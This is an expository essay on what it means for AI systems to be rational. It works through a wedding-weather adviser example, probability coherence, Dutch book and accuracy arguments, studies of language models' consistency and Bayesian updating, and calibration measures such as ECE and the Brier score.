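# Whether AI Will Become More Rational: Coherence, Calibration and Goal Achievement

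## What "rational" means when it is said of a machine

Rationality means being guided by reason in what one believes and does. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed the idea with people in mind, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later made it a design goal. They never settled on one definition. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found several in use, often borrowed from the study of humans. A prediction that AI will become more rational can therefore mean several things, and one of them may come true without the others.

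Take an AI adviser that helps a couple who want to marry in a garden on Saturday. On Thursday it reads the weather data, states the chance of rain and decides whether to move the wedding indoors, into a hall. Suppose the couple would score a dry garden wedding at 100, a wet one at 0, and the hall at 60 whatever the weather. The adviser puts the chance of rain at 30% and keeps the wedding in the garden. One can then ask:

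- Are its beliefs consistent? If it gives rain 30% and a minute later gives a dry day 80%, the two figures add up to 110%, and at least one of them has to go.
- Are its probabilities borne out? Collect all the Saturdays for which it gave 30%. If rain fell on half of them, the figure was too low, however neatly the adviser's numbers add up.
- Do its preferences fit together? An adviser that ranks the garden above a marquee, the marquee above the hall and the hall above the garden has no best option to recommend.
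- Does it get what it aims at? Over many weddings its choices may earn the couples high scores, or they may do worse than the simple rule "always book the hall".

("Belief" and "preference" here stand for what the adviser states and chooses; whether a language model has beliefs at all is a separate dispute.)

Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs well, judged by consistency, evidence and accuracy. It covers the questions about consistency and whether probabilities are borne out. Instrumental rationality means choosing means suited to one's goals, and it covers the questions about preferences and results. An adviser can have either kind without the other. It may forecast very well and still keep the party in the garden at a 70% chance of rain, when the garden is worth 30 on average and the hall 60. Or it may put the chance of rain at 90% when the evidence supports 50%, and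 still pick the right venue, because the hall is the better choice whenever the chance is above 40%.

An agent can leave a means unused without being instrumentally irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that an agent's aims and beliefs clash only when it intends an end, believes that it will reach the end only if it intends a certain means now, and does not intend the means. An adviser that intends to keep the guests dry but has not booked the hall is not incoherent if it is counting on a marquee, or if it knows that the hall takes bookings until Friday night.

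### Coherence and responding to reasons

Incoherence is a conflict among an agent's own aims, beliefs and actions, so an agent can be coherent and still be badly wrong about the world. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol, believing it is gin, is coherent. So is an adviser that relies on star charts, puts the chance of rain at 5% and of a dry day at 95%, and keeps a wedding in the garden despite black clouds.

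Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality. As Way (2022) explains in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, people are structurally rational when their attitudes fit together, and substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what their evidence supports. The astrologer-adviser is structurally rational but fails badly at substantive rationality.

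Consistency and responsiveness to reasons require different tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), a verdict of incoherence usually concerns a combination of attitudes, and one can reach it without deciding which attitude is mistaken or knowing anything about the agent's situation. A tester can catch the adviser's inconsistency between 30% and 80% without looking outside. To judge whether the adviser responded well to reasons, the tester must know which data it had and what those data supported. Consistency is therefore much easier to test in an AI system, which also makes a good result easy to overrate.

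Some philosophers hold that rationality is nothing more than coherence. John Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, argues that a person's rationality depends only on what is in their mind, so two people with identical minds are equally rational. But what a person's reasons require, and whether the person manages to do it, depend partly on the outside world, so rationality cannot be the same property as responding correctly to reasons. His example is a homeowner who takes every usual step to insure a house but misses a clause that excludes its cedar roof. If the roof had been slate, the owner's mind could have been exactly the same and the house would have been covered. Similarly, if two copies of the adviser run on the same data and one hall's booking system loses the reservation without notice, the copies are equally rational on Broome's view, though only one has secured a hall.

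Broome adds that reasons can outweigh one another, while the requirements of rationality are strict. If a demon threatens to destroy the world unless you hold contradictory beliefs, you have excellent reason to hold them, but you will not be fully rational if you do.

Defenders of the reasons view reply that only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available should count. On this version, the drinker with the petrol makes no mistake unless the bottle gave some sign of what was in it. Broome rejects this restriction because, according to common sense, the mere fact that your child is badly hurt is a reason to go to hospital. On beliefs, though, he is in a minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality reports that most epistemologists count ignoring one's evidence as irrational, and that few now accept a theory of rational belief based on coherence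 alone.

Another proposal is that incoherence is only a sign that at least one of the attitudes must lack good reasons, which would make the distinction shallow. A numerical example from the same entry counts against this. Suppose the weather data permit a credence (a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1) of either 0.60 or 0.61 in rain, and so of either 0.40 or 0.39 in a dry day. An adviser with credences of 0.61 in rain and 0.40 in a dry day is incoherent, because the two add up to 1.01, even though each is reasonable on its own. A defender of the proposal could reply that evidence always fixes a single exact credence, but that is hard to believe of a weather forecast. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) conclude that the two kinds of rationality are distinct, and that coherence is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind.

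Whether rain falls on 30% of the days that get a 30% forecast depends on the weather as well as on the forecaster, and so does whether the wedding goes well. By Broome's test, then, neither calibration nor goal achievement is rationality. The couple would still care about both, which is a good reason to name the specific standard each time instead of calling a machine "rational".

### Definitions in AI research

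AI researchers have mostly judged systems by what they do rather than how they reason, partly because behaviour is easier to observe, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the textbook definition in their chapter *Intelligent Agents*. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. It is rational if, for every possible history of perceptions, it takes the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given that history and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

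Whether a choice is rational depends on its expected result, not its actual one. At a 30% chance of rain, the garden is worth 70 on average and the hall 60, so the garden is the rational choice even if Saturday turns out wet. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His choice was rational but unlucky. It would have been irrational to cross a busy road without looking, because looking first raises expected performance. By the same rule, the adviser should wait for a better forecast on Friday instead of deciding on Thursday's data, if it can do so without losing anything.

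Whether a machine counts as rational also depends on how its performance is measured. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. If it earns a point for each clean square at each moment, no program does better. If it also loses a point for every move, the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean. If it instead earns points for the dirt it collects, it is rational to clean up, dump the dirt on the floor and start again.

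So the definition doesn't assess whether a goal is worth having, because the measure comes from outside. It also sets no condition on how the agent chooses its action. A table that listed the right move for every history would qualify, even if it contained nothing we had to call a belief or a preference. The definition also ignores the resources needed to compute the answer, which the rival standard of bounded optimality takes into account.

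*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects more broadly that once maximising utility is the standard of correct conduct, it has become a moral theory, and nobody could then be both rational and unethical. This is not very convincing, because the paper itself grants that utility need have no moral content. A burglar's performance, for example, could be measured by how much he steals. The paper's better point is that people ordinarily connect being rational with having reasons one could give for a choice, which an agent does not need in order to score highly.

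A second definition is common among people who write about the future of AI. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) pairs epistemic rationality, which he defines as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, with instrumental rationality, which he defines as systematically achieving one's values. The word "systematically" rules out lucky guesses, as "expected" does in Russell and Norvig's definition. Yudkowsky's definition includes accurate belief as a separate part of rationality. In the textbook definition, accuracy matters only so far as it raises the score, and at least one of Yudkowsky's readers has argued that this is the only good reason to care about it. Yudkowsky's definition leaves open what to do when an accurate belief gets in the way of a goal and does not, by itself, determine how to score a 30% forecast of rain when the day is dry.

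Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, wrote their definition with language-based systems in mind. They list four "axioms", which they call necessary and not sufficient:

- Information grounding: the agent decides on the basis of factual reality. The adviser uses actual weather data and does not invent a forecast.
- Logical consistency: it avoids contradicting itself and gives the same decision when the same problem comes in other words.
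- Invariance from irrelevant context: the colour of the bridesmaids' dresses makes no difference to the chance of rain.
- Orderability of preference: it can rank garden, marquee and hall, and picks the top one by expected outcome.

These are axioms only in a loose sense, since no theorem follows from them. They are closer to a useful list of the things that go wrong with language models. None of them requires probabilities to match what happens, so an adviser might satisfy all four and still give a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains half the time. Grounding seems too strong a requirement. An adviser misled by a broken barometer is wrong about the facts but may have reasoned well from its evidence, in which case it would still count as rational under Russell and Norvig's definition.

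### Rationality and intelligence

If people are any guide, a more intelligent agent is not necessarily a more rational one. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued this from studies that give the same people intelligence tests and reasoning problems. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which means that intelligence scores account for about 4 to 12% of the variation in performance on such tasks. Several well-known biases are nearly independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. One of them is framing, where "30% chance of rain" and "70% chance of staying dry" lead to different choices. This is probably because intelligent people notice that the two versions are equivalent when they see both, but have no cue to look for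 the other version when they see only one.

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, perhaps because fluid intelligence helps people to drop a wrong first impression. Part of the variation in rationality remains unexplained. It is unclear how much of this applies to machines, because AI models differ from one another far more than people do, and a correlation among people cannot show what happens when a developer makes a network a hundred times larger. The human evidence does show that someone can be intelligent without being equally rational. The reverse is also possible, since a table of past rainfall can supply well-calibrated probabilities of rain without any real intelligence.

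### How a language model is made and used

Today the adviser in the example would most likely be a large language model (LLM), a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. This process doesn't reward truth or consistency as such, and the network gets the same credit for predicting a horoscope as for predicting a weather bulletin. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers further, using examples of good answers, ratings from people who compare answers, and rewards on tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a working program. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that LLMs that look irrational have not failed at what they were trained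 to do; researchers are measuring them against a different standard. This applies most to pretraining. Rewards for checkable answers bring training closer to that standard, while human ratings may or may not, since a rater can easily prefer a confident "no rain" to an honest 30% chance of rain.

A language model answers by computing a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. The adviser may write "30%" on one run and "45%" on the next, from identical data. Since the hall becomes the better choice above 40%, the couple's venue can depend on the random draw. The operator can have the software always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation when the question is identical,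 but rewording the question can still change the answer. The probability that the network gives to the token "30" is also different from the chance of rain that the finished sentence states. Anyone who wants to know the adviser's credence has to choose between a single stated figure, an average over many runs, and the probability that the network gives to "yes" when asked whether it will rain, and these may differ.

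Many current models also write reasoning text before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the adviser can set out the scores, work out that the garden is worth 70 on average, and compare that with 60 before it names a venue. Developers reinforce this by rewarding reasoning that ends in correct answers, though the text may not accurately record the computation that produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues liken an LLM's immediate output to fast, intuitive human thinking, and consider self-criticism and debate between several models closer to slow deliberation. They cite an experiment by Du and colleagues in which rounds of debate raised factual accuracy by 7.2 to 15.9%, depending on the task. A model can also use tools, such as a weather service or a calculator. The couple's adviser is then a network together with its instructions, tools and sampling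 settings. Changing the instructions, tools or settings can make the advice more or less consistent without changing the network.

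## Consistent beliefs: logic and the laws of probability

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose the wedding adviser believes that Saturday will be dry, that its barometer is working, and that if the barometer is working, Saturday will be wet. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so a tester who compared beliefs only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

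Logical consistency is a poor standard for an agent that is only fairly sure of things. An adviser might forecast the weather for 500 Saturdays in a dry climate, give each a 99% chance of staying dry, and count anything above 95% as a belief. It then believes of each Saturday that it will be dry. But if the days are independent, the chance that all 500 stay dry is under 1%, so it also believes that at least one will be wet. These 501 beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to say which one the adviser should give up. This is a version of the lottery paradox, which is one reason most work on consistency now deals with credences.

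### The laws of probability

Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is below 0.
- A statement that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a credence of 1.
- If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

The familiar rules follow from these. Credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. The credence in "rain and wind" cannot be higher than the credence in rain. The credence in "rain or wind" must equal the credence in rain plus the credence in wind, minus the credence in both, because days with both would otherwise be counted twice.

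A conditional credence, written P(A | B), is the credence in A supposing that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). If the adviser gives a 40% chance that a front arrives by Saturday, a 60% chance of rain if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, then by the law of total probability its credence in rain must be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Perfect coherence would also require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, which no real machine can achieve.

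The axioms apply to credences held at one moment. An adviser could move from 30% on Thursday to 90% on Friday for no reason and be coherent on both days. Coherence over time needs a further rule: on learning some evidence E and nothing else, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E. Bayes' rule gives the figure:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, the credence after the evidence. Suppose the adviser's prior for rain is 30%, and the adviser knows that the barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The overall probability that the barometer falls is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If it falls, the credence in rain should rise to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so the wedding should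 move to the hall.

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a probability, but not what probability to start from. An adviser that started at 5% would reach only 17% on the same evidence. It would keep the wedding in the garden, and its beliefs would be just as coherent.

### Two arguments for coherence

One argument against having a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is that it leads to a sure loss in betting. An adviser with these credences would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. If it buys both for 1.20, exactly one pays, so it loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could instead buy the two tickets from the adviser for 0.80 and be certain to collect 1.00. An agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its credences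 break the axioms of probability.

A similar argument supports Bayes' rule. Suppose the adviser has the credences of the barometer example but plans to raise its credence in rain to 0.80 if the barometer falls, instead of the 0.63 that Bayes' rule gives. A bookmaker who knows the plan pays the adviser 0.63 today for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, with the sale cancelled if the barometer does not fall. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker sells the adviser the same kind of ticket for 0.80. The two tickets cancel out, so the adviser loses 0.17 whether or not it rains. To make the adviser also lose if the barometer does not fall, the bookmaker sells it another ticket today, for just under 0.04, that pays 0.10 if the barometer falls. The adviser now loses about 0.11 if the barometer falls and 0.04 if it doesn't.

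The obvious objection is that an agent can decline to bet, and that losing money is a practical misfortune, not a fault in one's beliefs. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal a fault that was already there. The adviser can see that the rain ticket and the dry ticket together are worth exactly 1.00, yet its credences imply a value of 1.20, so it has given the same pair two different values. I think this reply is mostly right, but it assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. That assumption is natural for small stakes, but someone who doubts the addition axiom could still reject it.

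The philosopher James Joyce published an argument in 1998 that doesn't rely on bets. He measured how far credences are from the truth, where the ideal credence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one. One such measure is squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and its ideal. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and they score the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the adviser could have been certain in advance that credences of 0.5 would be closer to the truth.

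The reason is easy to see on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. Coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0), which represents rain, and (0, 1), which represents no rain. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends. In general, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. No alternative to a coherent set is more accurate in every outcome. Moving from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, for example, lowers the error to 0.18 if it rains but raises it to 0.98 if it doesn't.

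The main objection is that the argument depends on squaring the errors. If the gaps are added without squaring, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 give a total of 1.0, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantage disappears. The reply is that unsquared error is a bad measure of accuracy because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects an average gap of 0.48 from reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 from reporting 1. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. The theorem also holds for other continuous scores that strictly favour honest reports.

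Neither argument shows which coherent credences an incoherent adviser should adopt. The accuracy theorem guarantees that some coherent pair beats 0.6 and 0.6, but the evidence might favour 0.6 and 0.4, and an adviser that changed its credences to 0.1 and 0.9 would be coherent but much worse off if it rained. This matters for the experiments on language models, several of which test whether consistency can substitute for accuracy.

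### Consistency of stated probabilities

In early work, which used small models, Betz and Richardson (2023, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*) trained networks on synthetic texts and found that the networks' degrees of belief were inconsistent overall. Further training on texts the networks had generated gradually made those degrees of belief more coherent.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and twelve concerned political and social developments. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into expressions that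 should equal zero under the axioms of probability, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

The models' errors had the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, while sums with more added than subtracted terms came out too high. Answers pulled towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a model starts from coherent probabilities of 0.4 for rainy, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.6 for rainy or cold, but reports each figure moved a fifth of the way towards 0.5. It answers 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58. The first two answers add up to 0.68, when they should add up to the third, 0.58.

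Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation of this kind, borrowed from a theory of human judgement in which people combine a few mental samples with a prior. They acknowledge that a rival theory, random noise, fits the answers about as well. The larger models in each family deviated less, though none was fully coherent.

Consistency tests are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can score a prediction about 2028 until 2028. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) introduces ten checks and applies them to questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. One check compares a claim with its negation, another compares two wordings of the same question, and a third tests whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B). The main score is a version of the Dutch book. It measures the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting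 against the forecasts in a market with a fixed pricing formula. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation score about 0.01, the threshold for failing. The adviser's 0.6 and 0.6 would score about 0.04.

On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check in 58% of cases and the rewording check in 56%.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicted accuracy by comparing each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. Across forecasters, with all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. The conditional check had the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check's correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where the less consistent forecasters were if anything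 more accurate. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than a general test of ability did, though the number of forecasters was small.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini logically related questions, treated its answers as prices, and replaced them with the prices a profit-seeking trader would have moved them to. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. This is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees that a better coherent set of forecasts exists but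 not that a given adjustment will find it.

### Passing a consistency test without reasoning

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the rewording check and a version of the law of total probability. Checked against their full list, it passes seven of the ten conditions. The three it fails combine probabilities in ways that a constant 50% cannot satisfy. For instance, 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Under the betting score, those three checks also had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A check that a forecaster can pass by always answering 50% is unlikely to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

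*Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) examines an even easier way to pass, called vacuous coherence. Mohammad and Hasan tested four small open models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles in ordinary language, each with a set of premises and a conclusion. They asked each model separately whether the premises entail the conclusion and whether they entail its negation, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no". They counted a violation only if the two "yes" probabilities added up to more than 1.

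The model Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, so it ranks first by violations alone. But its two "yes" probabilities added up to only 0.115 on average, and under the researchers' rule for turning probabilities into verdicts, it took a side on just 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B, whose two probabilities added up to about 1.7, took a side on 79.4% and contradicted itself on every problem.

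This test of coherence checks only one consequence of the probability axioms, that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 1. The total of 0.115 breaks no axiom, because the questions were about entailment, and premises often entail neither a claim nor its negation. For example, "Some guests are vegetarian" entails neither that the bride's uncle is vegetarian nor that he isn't, so the right answer to both questions is "no". If the two figures were instead credences in a claim and its negation, the axioms would require them to add up to exactly 1.

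Qwen2.5-3B usually answered "no" to both questions with high confidence, so Mohammad and Hasan's description of it as abstaining is inexact. On puzzles where the conclusion or its negation does follow, one of those answers is wrong. The models are small and far from the frontier, and I would not rely much on the exact figures. But it follows from simple algebra that any model whose two "yes" probabilities never add up to more than 1 gets a perfect score, whether or not it understood any of the premises.

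A forecaster could pass even a large set of consistency checks while knowing nothing about the world, although Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent picture of it. The forecaster could treat every basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin, giving 0.5 to each, 0.25 to any two together and 0.75 to at least one of two. It would need to understand "and", "or" and "not", but its answers would satisfy all the axioms of probability. It would even obey Bayes' rule, but because it treats the questions as unrelated, seeing rain on any number of Saturdays would not change its credence in rain on the next.

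### Revising credences on evidence

Testing whether a system updates its beliefs correctly requires a task where the answer given by Bayes' rule can be calculated. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The 624 possible users differ in how they weigh departure time, duration, stops and price. A program that starts with all of them equally likely and applies Bayes' rule picks the right flight from new sets of options 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

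Language models fell well short. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% after one round to 42% after five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their results.

A coherent model could still score low if it updated correctly from a different prior. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a Google Research summary of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. But a coherent agent that started with that assumption would drop it as a user kept choosing expensive direct flights, unless it had been almost certain at the start. Several models' scores hardly changed between the first round and the last, which suggests that those models barely updated.

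Training helped a great deal. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on example conversations, some with an assistant that always chose the right flight and some with the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in early rounds. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better. After five rounds, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 37% without training, 61% with training on right answers and 76% with training on the Bayesian guesses. A likely reason is that the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on evidence the model also has. The skill carried over to hotel recommendations and to an online shop with real products.

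A model could learn to make Bayesian choices without holding anything like Bayesian credences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the same fine-tuned models, mainly Gemma. The Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires here. When the Bayes-trained version was wrong, it tended to prefer the ideal assistant's second choice to its third.

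Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether simple statistical models could recover, from the network's internal activity, the credences about the user that Bayes' rule prescribes. They could do so from the middle layers, and more accurately for the Bayes-trained version. Because a network may carry information that it never uses, the researchers also altered the internal activity to insert a different belief about the user. The recommendations shifted only partly in the expected direction, and no single layer was responsible. Copying the internal beliefs of the Bayes-trained version into the other version raised its agreement with the ideal, though not to the level of the Bayes-trained version. For this one task, the training seems to have produced usable credences as well as good recommendations.

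Models without such training are less consistent. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt. A Bayesian who regarded the examples as interchangeable would ignore the order. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how much models' beliefs changed during long interactions with the change required by Bayes' rule. The two roughly matched at first, but matched less closely as the interaction went on.

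More favourable results may reflect an easy test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. The two matched closely, though the deviations were statistically significant. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model had called the evidence impossible if the hypothesis was false. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so a model could match it without weighing the prior against the evidence.

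### Frontier models in 2026

The most recent test covers much stronger models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them to apply the law of total probability to something they first had to infer. One item gives reports from several sources on whether a textile plant will close, along with the sources' track records. One source is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant closes, that the paper is careful, that the plant closes if the paper is careful, and that it closes if the paper is careless. The correct probability that the paper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave these three probabilities correctly but put the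 overall chance of closure at 40% would contradict itself.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined one in log-odds, a scale on which a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some items in three wordings, to separate contradictions that persist across wordings from answers that just fluctuate.

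| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

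On average, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of their own combined answers. The data rule out a persistent gap of zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and the estimates have wide uncertainty because they rest on only 83 cases. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent gap gives extra weight to large contradictions, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

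Every model did well when the puzzle was essentially a calculation with all the numbers supplied. The gaps grew when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models had little trouble with simpler checks, and each model's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. o1-mini appeared far less coherent on negations, but it was forecasting real events, while Potash's prompts contained all the information needed. Models that are coherent on self-contained puzzles may not be as coherent when they make forecasts.

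Longer reasoning did not make models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and when a different wording of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more consistent.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of coherent ones. Part of this is unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but a user can still use the gaps to spot unreliable answers without knowing the right one. Replacing those answers is harder, because a model's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39 to 49% of all cases, depending on the model. Where the two differed greatly, the combined answer was better in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

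## Calibration: probabilities that match what happens

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about how often it rains. One wet Saturday cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, and even ten Saturdays show little. If the true chance of rain is 30% on each of the ten, there is only a 27% chance that exactly three will be wet.

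The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin / all forecasts) × |average forecast in bin − share that happened|

When a language model answers questions, the forecast is its confidence in an answer, and the event is that the answer is right. The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but a poorly calibrated forecaster can also score 0, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 61% chance of rain on ten days that all turn out wet, and 69% on ten days of which three are wet. The average forecast is 65%, and it rained on 65% of the days, so a bin from 60% to 70% adds nothing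 to the ECE.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), needs no bins. Zero is perfect, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the days by the forecast they received.

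- Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its share of wet days, averaged over all days.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It is high if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall share of wet days times the overall share of dry days. It depends only on the weather.

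If it rains on three days out of ten, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. Forecaster C gives 10% on the wet days and 80% on the dry ones.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
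| B: 80% on wet days, 10% on dry days | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 | 0.13 |
| C: 10% on wet days, 80% on dry days | 0.691 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.691 | 0.83 |

For B, miscalibration is 0.3 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.019, and resolution is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21. B's Brier score is less than a tenth of A's, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is not, because A's forecasts are useless for telling one day from another.

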